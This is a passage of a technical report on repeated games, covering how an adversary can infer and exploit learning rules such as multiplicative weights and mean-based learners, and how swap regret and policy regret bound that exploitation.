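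A randomising learner is harder to identify, because one move rarely rules anything out. The attacker can instead use Bayes' rule to weight each candidate $M$ by how probable it made the moves $b_1, \dots, b_t$ that the learner actually played:

$$P(M \mid b_1,\dots,b_t) \propto P(M)\prod_{s=1}^{t} p_M(b_s \mid \text{history before round } s).$$

In matching pennies, an attacker can test whether a multiplicative-weights learner has a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.5 by showing heads once and watching the learner's next move. The learner then shows heads with probability 0.55 if the rate is 0.1 and 0.75 if it is 0.5, so seeing heads multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by only 1.36. If the attacker alternates heads and tails, the learner returns to an even mix every second round, and the attacker can repeat the test. Starting from even odds, the attacker needs roughly 35 repetitions,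 or 70 rounds, to reach odds of about 20 to 1. It loses nothing on average during the test, because it shows tails when the learner favours heads.

In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) assign weights to candidate models of the opponent that differ in how deeply they reason about the other agent. A level-1 agent treats its opponent as non-strategic and predicts the opponent's moves from their past frequencies. A level-2 agent assumes its opponent is a level-1 agent, and so on.

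In their first experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two targets, one worth +50 and the other −50. An adaptive opponent kept a running average of the agent's choices and put the reward behind the target the agent seemed less likely to choose. An ordinary Q-learner scored close to −20, while a level-2 agent, which modeled its opponent as a Q-learner, scored around 40. That model was wrong, but it probably worked because a Q-learner and the actual opponent both respond to the agent's recent choices in the same direction.

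Overestimating the opponent did more damage. A level-3 agent exploited a level-2 opponent but failed against a level-1 opponent, because it anticipated reasoning that the opponent didn't do. Gallego and colleagues then gave the agent models of both opponents and had it count each model's correct predictions. The agent put most of its weight on the right model and recovered its advantage. Counting is cruder than Bayes' rule, which would discard a deterministic model at its first mistake. If one model is always right and the other is right half the time, counting leaves their weights near 2/3 and 1/3.

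An attacker may not need to identify the rule at all. For randomising learners, Ahmadi and colleagues treat each candidate as a slot machine with an unknown average payout. For every candidate, the attacker prepares a sequence of $2m$ moves, one block to fill the memory and one to profit, as in the block plan described earlier. It then uses a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines, which tries all the sequences and gradually concentrates on those that pay best. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the attacker's expected total is at least

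$$\tfrac12\,\text{OPT} - O\!\left(\sqrt{|F|\,m\,T} + m\right),$$

where OPT is the best expected total against the true rule. The square root is the cost of exploration. With ten candidates and a memory of ten moves it comes to about 0.32 points a round in a game of 1,000 rounds and 0.03 in a game of 100,000, leaving aside the constant factor.

The guarantee assumes that the true rule is on the list and that the attacker can clear the learner's memory by playing a "blank" action worth zero to both players. If the true rule is not on the list but has an equally short memory, the attacker will still find the best of its prepared sequences, though that sequence may earn far less than half of OPT. The method does not cover a learner that never forgets, because each experiment would permanently change it.

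### Working out the payoffs

An attacker that knows the family of the rule can infer the payoff table along with the rule. Blum and Dutz study symmetric zero-sum games in which every round is a win, a loss or a tie, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The attacker lists every combination of payoff table and tie-breaking order, predicts the move that most combinations imply, and deletes the combinations that implied a wrong move, so each mistake removes at least half of the list. With three actions, there are only two possible tables and six tie-breaking orders, so the attacker makes at most three mistakes. The list grows very quickly with more actions, but the number of mistakes rises only with the square of the number of actions.

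Correct predictions don't guarantee a win. Blum and Dutz construct a six-action game in which an attacker adopts a wrong payoff table. The attacker predicts every move of its opponent correctly and expects to win each round, but it loses two rounds out of three and ties the third. Nothing in the opponent's behaviour contradicts the table, so the attacker never discovers its mistake.

The attacker can avoid this trap by making the opponent demonstrate the winning replies. Against an opponent that always plays the best response to the previous move, the attacker tries each action once and notes the opponent's next move. Against follow-the-leader, the attacker must repeat each action often enough to outweigh everything it played before, which takes runs of 1, 3, 9, 27 rounds and so on. The table gives the maximum number of rounds the attacker can fail to win while learning.

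| Opponent's rule | Three actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the attacker's last move | 4 | 11 |
| Best response to the attacker's least-used move ("gambler's fallacy") | 8 | 29 |
| Repeat after a win, switch after a loss or tie | 13 | 181 |
| Follow-the-leader | 14, plus later prediction errors | 29,525, plus later prediction errors |

After this phase, the attacker wins every round against the first three opponents and nearly every round against follow-the-leader. If follow-the-leader uses only a fixed number of recent rounds, runs of that length are enough, and the number of rounds needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of actions.

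All four opponents are deterministic and know the payoffs from the start. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's payoffs from its behaviour, but most methods assume that the agent already acts almost optimally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and ask what an observer can infer from actions alone when the agent is still discovering its payoffs.

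The observer can recover little more than the best action from a no-regret learner. If it guesses that the learner's latest action is the best one, its total loss exceeds the learner's regret by at most one point. But no method can reliably recover the other payoffs, because a learner that happened to play its best action from the start would have no regret and would reveal nothing about how much worse the alternatives were.

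A Boltzmann learner reveals more, because it keeps playing inferior actions at a rate that depends on their payoffs. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is its current estimate of the action's payoff. If the estimates converge to the true payoffs, the frequencies of two actions $a$ and $b$ eventually reveal the difference between them:

$$R(a)-R(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

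With $\beta = 2$, a learner that plays $a$ 73% of the time and $b$ 27% of the time values $a$ about half a point higher than $b$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can approximate the payoffs from these frequencies if it knows $\beta$ and the sum of the payoffs.

Their learner faces fixed rewards rather than a rival, so an attacker would have to hold its own strategy steady during each measurement. An attacker could find its Stackelberg strategy if it knew the learner's best response to each of the attacker's mixed strategies, but manipulation often requires knowing more than that. In the three-column game described earlier, the attacker profits because the middle column falls far behind during the first half, and an attacker that knew only the best responses could not tell how long that deficit would last.

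Another source of information is the way the learner's policy changes. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume that the agent learns by a policy-gradient rule,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\gamma^t R\,\nabla\ln\pi(a_t \mid s_t,\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the agent's policy $\pi$, $\alpha$ is its learning rate, $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards and $R$ is the reward for its latest action. If an observer knew the parameters before and after an update, it could solve for $R$. But the observer sees only states and actions, so it groups every $B$ consecutive runs of the task into a bundle, trains a copy of the policy on each bundle, and fits a reward function that explains how the copies change from one bundle to the next.

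A larger bundle provides more data but mixes together policies that have already drifted apart. If the policy changes by at most $\epsilon$ between runs of $T$ steps, any two policies in a bundle differ by at most $d = (B-1)\epsilon$. Sivakumar and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of a copy is then, with high probability, at most

$$2d^2 + \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d + \frac{4}{BT}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

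where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $\delta$ controls the probability that the bound fails. The last term shrinks as the bundle grows, and the other two increase. When $\epsilon$ is small, the observer can use large bundles, so a slow learner is easier to read. The method still requires a lot of prior knowledge: the observer must know the type of update and the learning rate, and must see every state and action.

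### Acting on advice that may be wrong

An attacker can also get information from other sources, such as a machine-learning model trained on the learner's past games. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* considers two kinds of advice, a simulator of the learner and a prediction of its payoffs. The attacker uses either one to look for its Stackelberg strategy, so the advice helps it reach the baseline rather than manipulate the learner.

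An attacker with good advice can need much less exploration. To get close to its Stackelberg value against some mean-based learners, an attacker without advice needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with its number of actions. If it has a simulator that is itself a no-regret learner and points to a nearly correct strategy, the number of rounds grows only polynomially, even counting those played against the simulator.

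If the attacker can't trust the advice, it has to test it, and testing can be expensive. One of the paper's examples has these payoffs:

| | Learner: left | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: top** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Attacker: bottom** | 1, −5 | −10, −1 |

The learner prefers left as long as the attacker plays top at least two-thirds of the time. At exactly two-thirds, the attacker earns its Stackelberg value of 1/3 of a point a round. If the attacker followed slightly wrong advice that put the threshold at 70%, it would still earn 0.3 points a round. But if the advice had put the threshold at 60%, the learner would have switched to right, and the attacker would have lost 4 points a round.

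To check the advice, the attacker can play top 75% of the time for a while, then 65%, and see whether the learner's response changes. If it does, the tipping point lies between 65% and 75%. Once the learner has switched to right, the attacker loses 3.5 points per round at 65%. Over a hundred such rounds it would lose 350 points, and earning them back at its Stackelberg value would take more than 1,000 rounds.

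In larger games, confirming the advice can take as many rounds as finding the strategy without it. The paper also proves that in some games, no method can guarantee the attacker, against every no-regret learner, both a payoff near its Stackelberg value when the advice is accurate and low regret when it is not. A no-regret learner only has to do well over the game as a whole, so it can behave misleadingly for long stretches.

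The attacker can do somewhat better against learners that keep their regret low over every sufficiently long stretch of play. It tries the advice, checks the results, and returns to its own no-regret rule if the results are poor. This guarantees at least the payoff it would get in some approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play that two no-regret learners can settle into. The guarantee is modest because a game can have many such equilibria, and this one may give the attacker a low payoff. In a simulated contest between park rangers and elephant poachers, rangers using this approach benefited from an accurate payoff prediction and switched to the no-regret rule when the prediction was wrong.

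### Fitting a model to people's learning

When none of the standard rules fits the learner, the attacker can train a flexible model to imitate it. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, for example, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had 101 people choose repeatedly between two buttons that sometimes earned them a snack. About two-thirds of the participants had unipolar or bipolar depression. Healthy participants and those with unipolar depression were less likely to press the same button again just after it had earned them a snack. Standard Q-learning predicts the opposite whatever its parameters, because a reward always raises the estimated value of the action that earned it. The Q-learning models still found the better button, so a check on overall performance would not have revealed the error. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one choice to the next, predicted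 people's choices better than any of the conventional models.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this kind of model to build an attack. They trained a network to predict people's choices in ordinary versions of a task, froze it, and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. They then tested the adversary on new people recruited online. In two of the three tasks, the network received each person's choices during the test, and the adversary used the network's internal state as a running estimate of what that person had learned.

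| Task | People in training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the adversary's target |
| Respond to common signals, hold back on rare ones | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Trust game, adversary maximises its earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a random or a fair partner |
| Trust game, adversary equalises earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with the other two partners |

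In the first task, the adversary decided before each choice which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not give its target square more rewards than the other. It rewarded the target when the person was likely to choose it, and the other square when the person was likely not to. If the person tended to alternate, for example, the adversary put a reward on the other square right after the person had chosen it, when they were likely to switch back to the target.

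In the second task, people had to press a key for 90% of the signals and not press it for the rest. The adversary controlled only the order of the 350 signals and did not see the individual's responses. Using only training data from other people, it placed more of the rare signals towards the end, when those people had made more mistakes. This produced a small increase of about two errors.

The adversary in these two tasks controlled the rewards or the signals, which a rival in a game normally cannot do. The trust game is closer to the attacks in this report because the adversary was a player. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and chose how much to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided what share to return. The version that maximised its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once the person was investing, and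 returned nothing in the last round.

This strategy resembles the luring attacks described earlier, but the experiment does not show that the adversary gained by manipulating people. A partner could keep nearly 40 units a round by credibly committing to return slightly more than a third of every tripled investment, because a self-interested person would then do best to invest everything. Dezfouli and colleagues compared their adversary only with random and fair partners.

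The first task also shows how much a wrong model weakens the attack. The adversary trained on people's data steered the fitted network to the target in 76.4% of choices, compared with 70% for real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the people in the training data and those in the test may explain part of the gap. When they set an adversary designed for Q-learning against the network fitted to people, the figure dropped to 58.1%. An adversary designed for people reached 55.2% against a Q-learner, compared with 73.4% for the adversary designed for Q-learners. Relative to an even split of 50%, using the wrong model removed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the adversary's effect. The level-2 agent of Gallego and colleagues could still succeed with a wrong model because it needed only the direction of its opponent's response, whereas this adversary had to predict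 when each person would switch.

A model that fits its training data well may still fail during an attack, because the adversary tries to steer people into situations that rarely arise in ordinary play and so have few examples in the training data. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks to limit this problem. If the attack still falls short, they proposed retraining the model on people's responses to the adversary, training a new adversary against it, and repeating the process. They expect this procedure to converge in many cases but did not test it.

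## Does a no-regret guarantee protect the learner?

In a zero-sum game it does, at least in the long run. Let $v$ be the learner's minimax value and let $\bar x$ be the mix of actions the attacker actually played over $T$ rounds, such as 60% heads and 40% tails. Whatever that mix is, some fixed action would have earned the learner at least $v$ a round against it. The learner's own average falls short of the best fixed action's by exactly its regret per round, so

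$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,b_t)=\max_b u_L(\bar x,b)-\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{T}\;\ge\; v-\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{T}.$$

For a no-regret learner, the last term goes to zero. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker chose its moves, so it holds for decoys as well as honest play.

The policy hill climber (PHC) described earlier lost 1/6 of a point a round in matching pennies because it lacks a no-regret guarantee. Over each cycle of bluff and bash, the attacker shows heads half the time, so the learner would have broken even by always showing the same side. Its whole loss is therefore regret, and it recurs every cycle.

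### What an attacker can still win from multiplicative weights

The regret term can matter in a game of limited length. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, worked out how much of it an attacker can collect from multiplicative weights in a zero-sum game. They began with a continuous-time version of the rule, in which the learner updates constantly instead of once a round. If the learner has $m$ actions and $h_b(T)$ is its final running total for action $b$, the attacker's total payoff is

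$$\frac1\eta\Bigl[\ln m-\ln\sum_b e^{\eta h_b(T)}\Bigr].$$

Only the final totals appear in this formula, so the order of the attacker's moves makes no difference. A decoy cycle that brings the learner's totals back to where they started earns the attacker nothing. The attacker does best by playing one fixed mix of moves, which it can compute efficiently.

That mix can still earn up to $\ln m/\eta$ points more than the minimax value over the whole game, because the learner starts with equal weights and takes time to abandon its bad actions. Suppose matching pennies had a third column in which the learner always forfeits a point to the attacker. If the attacker played the same even mix of heads and tails throughout, a learner with $\eta = 0.01$ would forfeit about 41 points before it had practically stopped using that column.

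A learner that updates once a round has another weakness, because its probabilities always lag one move behind. In matching pennies, the attacker can exploit this by alternating heads and tails. Against a learner with $\eta = 0.1$, the attacker wins an average of 0.1 points in every second round, when the learner still favours the attacker's previous move, or 0.05 points a round overall. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis extend this attack to any zero-sum game in which the learner has two best responses to one of the attacker's equilibrium strategies, and these score differently against some action in that strategy. The attacker splits the equilibrium mix into two halves and alternates between them.

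With payoffs between −1 and 1, the two effects together give the attacker at most

$$\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}$$

points beyond the minimax value. A low learning rate makes the first term large and a high one makes the second term large. The learner minimises the sum by setting $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is a rate of about 0.012, and the attacker can gain at most 118 points, or 0.012 a round. Over a million rounds the limit falls to 0.0012 a round. But if the learner keeps its rate at 0.1, the alternating attacker goes on earning 0.05 a round however long the game lasts, so multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule only if the rate is lower in longer games.

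*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) suggests that the learner cannot avoid this trade-off by switching to a similar rule. It considers follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, and constructs attacks that force regret of at least the order of $\max\{C_1/\eta,\;C_2\,\eta T\}$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the game.

### Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, guaranteeing the learner a minimum payoff also limits how much the attacker can earn. In other games, the attacker can earn far more than it could by committing to a fixed strategy, even when the learner's regret is close to zero.

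The proof by Deng and colleagues that the attacker can get close to its Stackelberg value also shows how long this takes. In the game of top and bottom, suppose the attacker plays top 55% of the time. Right then earns the learner 0.1 points a round more than left, so each round of left adds an average of 0.1 to its regret. If the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 60, it can play left in at most about 600 of them, and the attacker averages at least 4.26 points. If the attacker played top only 51% of the time, it would eventually earn more per round, but the learner could play left for up to 3,000 rounds without exceeding the same regret. The method requires that no mix of the learner's other actions does at least as well as the desired response against everything the attacker can play. Otherwise the attacker may be unable to make that response strictly best.

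If the learner has only two actions, the attacker can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. Suppose the actions are left and right. Always playing right would have changed the learner's action only in the rounds where it played left, so low regret means that left was close to a best response to the attacker's average mix of actions in those rounds. The attacker could have obtained the same response by committing to that mix, so it earned no more than its Stackelberg value there. The same reasoning applies to the rounds where the learner played right.

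The proof fails with three actions because a comparison with "always middle" combines the rounds where the learner played left with those where it played right. Good choices in one group can then offset a large mistake in the other. Deng and colleagues used this gap to construct an attack on mean-based rules.

### Mean-based rules

Let $\sigma_b(t)=\sum_{s<t}u_L(a_s,b)$ be the total that action $b$ would have earned before round $t$. A rule is $\gamma$-mean-based if

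$$\sigma_b(t)<\sigma_{b'}(t)-\gamma T\ \text{ for some } b' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_t(b)\le\gamma,$$

where $p_t(b)$ is the probability that the learner plays $b$ in round $t$. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ can shrink to zero as the game gets longer. In a game of 10,000 rounds, for example, multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.012$ gives an action that is 300 points behind the leader a probability below 3%, so it satisfies the condition with $\gamma = 0.03$.

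Braverman and colleagues, who introduced the class in earlier work on auctions, proved that it includes the usual versions of three popular no-regret rules:

- multiplicative weights;
- follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to each total and plays the action with the highest result;
- EXP3, a version of multiplicative weights for learners that see only the payoff of the action they played.

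Follow-the-leader also meets the definition, although it is not a no-regret rule.

The example in Deng and colleagues' proof is the three-column game introduced earlier. Here the small payoff $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and each cell again gives the attacker's payoff first.

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker: top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Attacker: bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

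The attacker's Stackelberg value is only 0 because the learner's best response is middle if the attacker commits to playing bottom more than half the time. In this example, the attacker plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500. The next table shows the results for a learner that always plays the action with the highest running total and breaks ties towards the left.

| Round | Attacker plays | Totals before the round (left, middle, right) | Learner plays | Attacker's payoff | Learner's payoff |
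|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top | 0, 0, 0 | left | 0 | +0.1 |
| 2 | top | 0.1, −1, 0 | left | 0 | +0.1 |
| 500 | top | 49.9, −499, 0 | left | 0 | +0.1 |
| 501 | bottom | 50, −500, 0 | left | 0 | −1 |
| 551 | bottom | 0, −450, 0 | left | 0 | −1 |
| 552 | bottom | −1, −449, 0 | right | +2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | bottom | −449, −1, 0 | right | +2 | 0 |

The learner earns 50 points in the first half, then loses 51 over the next 51 rounds before it switches from left to right. It plays right for the last 449 rounds, and the attacker finishes with 898 points.

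The attacker gains somewhat less, roughly three-quarters of a point a round, against a learner that uses multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.1$. This learner takes longer to settle on left in the first half, when the attacker loses 2 points each round the learner plays right.

At the end of the game, the three totals are −450, 0 and 0, while the learner has earned −1, so its regret is a single point. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) also goes through this attack period by period and concludes that a learner can be exploitable without suffering regret that grows with the length of the game. The arithmetic shows where the mistake is hidden. If the learner had played middle in the 449 rounds when it played right, it would have earned 449 points more. If it had also played middle in the 551 rounds when it played left, it would have lost 448 points. Regret records only the difference. (Swap regret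 counts the two groups separately, and keeping it low removes the attacker's advantage.)

The attack works on every mean-based learner because the attacker only has to know which action has the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues model the attack as steering a point whose coordinates are the learner's running totals. The space divides into regions, one for each action that can be in the lead, and the attacker's payoff depends on its own mix and the region the point is in. Several moves within one region can be merged into a single mix without changing the attacker's payoff, so a plan is a list of mixes and how long to play each. They proved that the best such plan gives the most that an attacker who fixes its plan in advance can guarantee against all mean-based learners. They left open how to find that plan, but conjectured that against a learner with $N$ actions, the attacker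 needs at most $N$ steps, or a repeating pattern of at most $N$ steps.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) establishes a limit on what an attacker can earn from any no-regret learner. The limit is the attacker's highest average payoff under any joint distribution of the two players' actions that leaves the learner without regret, and a linear program computes it quickly. In the three-column game, the best distribution puts 10/21 of the rounds on top and left and 11/21 on bottom and right, which gives the attacker about 1.05 points a round. The attack in the table earned 0.90, so it was already close to the limit.

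Real learners may concede less than the limit. Brown and colleagues showed that some no-regret learner always concedes it, but they had to design that learner specially. It follows an agreed schedule and reverts to an ordinary no-regret rule if the attacker departs from the schedule. The schedule may include actions that are worse than another action whatever the attacker does. A mean-based learner soon stops playing such actions, and in some games this holds the attacker to its Stackelberg value even though the general limit is higher.

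### Policy regret

Regret compares the learner's performance with that of a fixed action against the same attacker moves. But an attacker that reacts to the learner would have moved differently if the learner had played that fixed action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the comparison therefore describes an impossible situation, in which the attacker responds to one sequence of actions while the learner secretly plays another.

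In one example, an attacker runs its own copy of the learner's algorithm, EXP3, and penalises each action by the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. In a game where the learner loses a point whenever the attacker guesses its action, the attacker can do this by drawing its guesses from the copy. With two actions, the penalties push the learner back towards an even mix, and the learner loses about half a point a round. Either fixed action would have lost about as much against the same guesses, so the learner has almost no regret. But if the learner had actually repeated one action, the copy would have shifted its probability to the other, and the attacker's guesses would soon have been nearly always wrong.

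Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed policy regret, which takes the attacker's reaction into account. In terms of payoffs,

$$\text{PolicyRegret}(T)=\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L\bigl(a_t(b,\dots,b),\,b\bigr)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,b_t),$$

where $a_t(b,\dots,b)$ is the move the attacker would have made in round $t$ if the learner had played $b$ in every earlier round.

No learner can keep its policy regret low against every attacker. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an attacker that looks only at the learner's first action. If that action is the one the attacker has singled out, the attacker penalises the learner in every later round, whatever the learner does. A learner that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin is penalised this way half the time, though it would have avoided the penalties by always playing the other action. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because all actions lose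 equally after the first round.

A guarantee is possible if the attacker reacts only to the learner's last $m$ actions. The learner divides the game into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, repeats one action throughout each block, and gives its usual learning rule only the average result. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the attacker's memory contains nothing but the current action, so the learner observes what that action would earn if it played it all the time. If the usual rule has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

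$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

For a rule whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the best block length gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, this averages 0.01 points a round over a million rounds, compared with 0.001 for regret of $\sqrt T$. Many of the attackers described earlier fall outside this guarantee, because they keep track of everything the learner has observed.

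Low policy regret can also be worthless. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether it implies low external regret. Matching pennies shows that it does not, although policy regret seems to be the stricter measure. Suppose the attacker always shows the opposite of the learner's previous coin, and the learner shows heads in every round. The learner loses every round after the first, but it has practically no policy regret because it would have lost just as often by always showing tails. Its external regret per round is nearly the difference between a win and a loss, because tails would have matched the coins the attacker actually showed. A learner that alternated would have won every round after the first, but policy regret in this form compares the learner only with fixed actions.

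Policy regret doesn't detect the attack in the three-column game either. The attacker decided on 500 rounds of top and 500 of bottom before the game began and would have made those moves whatever the learner did, so the two kinds of regret are equal. But the attacker's plan depended on the learner's rule, so measuring how much the rule hurt the learner would require knowing what the attacker would have planned against a different rule.

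Budgets create a related difficulty because a player's past spending limits what it can spend later. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), a learner with a budget can no longer guarantee low regret against every rival, but it still can against a rival whose strategy stays fixed.

### Whether learning serves the learner

A player choosing a learning rule has to consider how its rival will respond to the rule as a whole. Brown and colleagues studied this choice as a game in which both players announce their algorithms before the first round. They asked when two players using no-swap-regret rules would have no reason to switch to different rules.

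Such players settle into a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither could gain by always swapping one of its actions for another. Either player could instead stop learning and commit to its Stackelberg strategy. In the game of top and bottom, two learners end up playing bottom and left and earn 1 point each. If the attacker commits instead, it earns nearly 5 points and the learner earns half as much as before, even though the learner's guarantee still holds.

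Brown and colleagues proved that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium in which neither player randomises), at least one of the two players gains substantially by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are the important exception, because commitment gains nothing there. Learning can also be unstable in games that have a pure equilibrium, such as the game of top and bottom. Brown and colleagues also found games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret learner never does worse, and may do better, by replacing its own no-swap-regret rule with one that has only the weaker guarantee.

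*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2022) draws a similar distinction for the player that commits first. In zero-sum games, any no-regret algorithm is close to the best one a player can commit to, but in other games it may be a poor choice. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns at least 1 point more than cooperating whatever the rival does, so a no-regret learner must defect almost all the time. Its rival then does best to defect as well, and both average about 1 point a round. If the learner instead committed to cooperating until its rival defected and to defecting ever after, the rival would do best to cooperate until almost the end, and both would average nearly 3. The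 learner's regret would be about 2 points a round, because defecting against a rival that kept cooperating would have earned 5.

A learner needs to know its rival's payoffs to be confident that such a threat will work. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, considered a learner that knows only its own payoffs. They call a learning rule Pareto-dominated if another rule does at least as well in the long run whatever the rival's payoffs, and clearly better for some of them. No-swap-regret rules are never dominated, but multiplicative weights and the other follow-the-regularised-leader rules are dominated in a large class of games.

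Their analysis treats a learning rule as a menu of all the long-run patterns of joint play that a rival could bring about against it. The rival picks the item it likes best. Every no-regret rule offers at least the items on the no-swap-regret menu, and a manipulable rule adds others. These additions can benefit the learner if the rival's favourite suits both players, as Guruganesh and colleagues found in some contract design problems. For menus with a finite number of corners, a no-regret rule is undominated exactly when none of the added items gives the learner its lowest payoff on that menu. Infinitely many rules meet this condition, and which of them is best for a learner depends on what its rival wants.

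## Which learning rules leave a rival nothing to gain from manipulation?

A learner can prevent any attacker from earning more than the attacker's Stackelberg value in the long run by keeping both its swap regret and its external regret low.

### Swap regret

Swap regret compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing each of its actions, wherever it played that action, with some fixed alternative:

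$$\text{SwapRegret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,\pi(b_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,b_t).$$

The function $\pi$ gives the replacement for each action. For example, it might replace right with middle and leave left unchanged. External regret is limited to functions that replace every action with the same single action, so it is never larger than swap regret.

The next table shows ten rounds of the three-column game, with the small payoff $\varepsilon$ set to zero for simplicity.

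| Rounds | Attacker plays | Learner plays | Learner's payoff | If always left | If always middle | If always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | top | left | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 6–10 | bottom | right | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

No single action, played every round, would have earned more than the learner did, so its external regret is zero. But it would have earned 5 more points by playing middle every time it played right, so its swap regret is 5. In the 1,000-round attack described earlier, the learner's external regret was 1 and its swap regret was 450.

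When a learner has only two actions, any no-regret rule also has low swap regret. The only replacement that swap regret considers and external regret doesn't is exchanging the two actions. Deng and colleagues point out that the gain from this exchange equals the gain from always playing one action plus the gain from always playing the other.

### Building a rule with low swap regret

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn a no-regret rule into one with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the no-regret rule for each of its actions. The copy for left looks for something better to play in the rounds when the learner would play left, and the other copies do the same for their own actions. Each round has three steps:

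1. Every copy recommends a mixed strategy.
2. The learner looks for a mixed strategy $p$ that the recommendations leave unchanged. If it drew an action from $p$ and then followed the recommendation of that action's copy, its overall probabilities would still be $p$. It plays this strategy.
3. The learner shows every copy the payoffs of all the actions, scaled by the probability it gave to that copy's own action.

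Suppose there are two actions, left and right. The copy for left recommends left with probability 0.9, and the copy for right recommends left with probability 0.3. The learner then plays left with probability 0.75, because $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.3=0.75$.

This choice of $p$ makes the learner's payoff equal to the sum of the copies' payoffs. Each copy has low external regret, so replacing its action with any fixed alternative would have gained little. Adding up the copies' regret bounds covers every combination of replacements.

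The construction also divides the learner's memory, which defeats the attack in the three-column game if play lasts long enough. During the first half, the learner mostly plays left, so the copy for left records a large deficit for the middle column. The copy for right records only a small one, because the learner rarely plays right. After the attacker switches to bottom, the learner moves from left to right as before. But the copy for right quickly starts to favor middle, which is now better, and the learner moves there, where the attacker loses 2 points a round.

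Protection takes more rounds when the learner has many actions. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* gives an upper bound of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ on the construction's swap regret for $N$ actions, compared with $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for the external regret of a good no-regret rule. Ignoring constants, a learner with 100 actions could still have a swap regret of 0.21 points a round after 10,000 rounds, ten times the figure for external regret.

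### Why the attacker cannot beat its Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues proved that an attacker facing a no-swap-regret learner averages no more than its Stackelberg value in the long run, even if it adapts its moves to everything the learner does. Their proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let $n_b$ be the number of rounds in which the learner played $b$, and let $x_b$ be the attacker's average mix of actions in those rounds. Swap regret is then

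$$\sum_b n_b\Bigl[\max_{b'}u_L(x_b,b')-u_L(x_b,b)\Bigr].$$

None of the terms is negative, so good choices in one group cannot offset a mistake in another. If the total is small, the learner's action was close to a best response in every group that contains many rounds. As in the two-action case, the attacker could have obtained that response by committing to $x_b$, so it earned little or nothing beyond its Stackelberg value in those groups.

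In the three-column game, the attacker makes its profit in the rounds when the learner plays right. Right is a best response only if the attacker plays bottom at most half the time. A learner with low swap regret therefore plays right for long only if the attacker mixes in about as many rounds of top as of bottom, and in each round of top the attacker gives up the 2 points it would earn by playing bottom.

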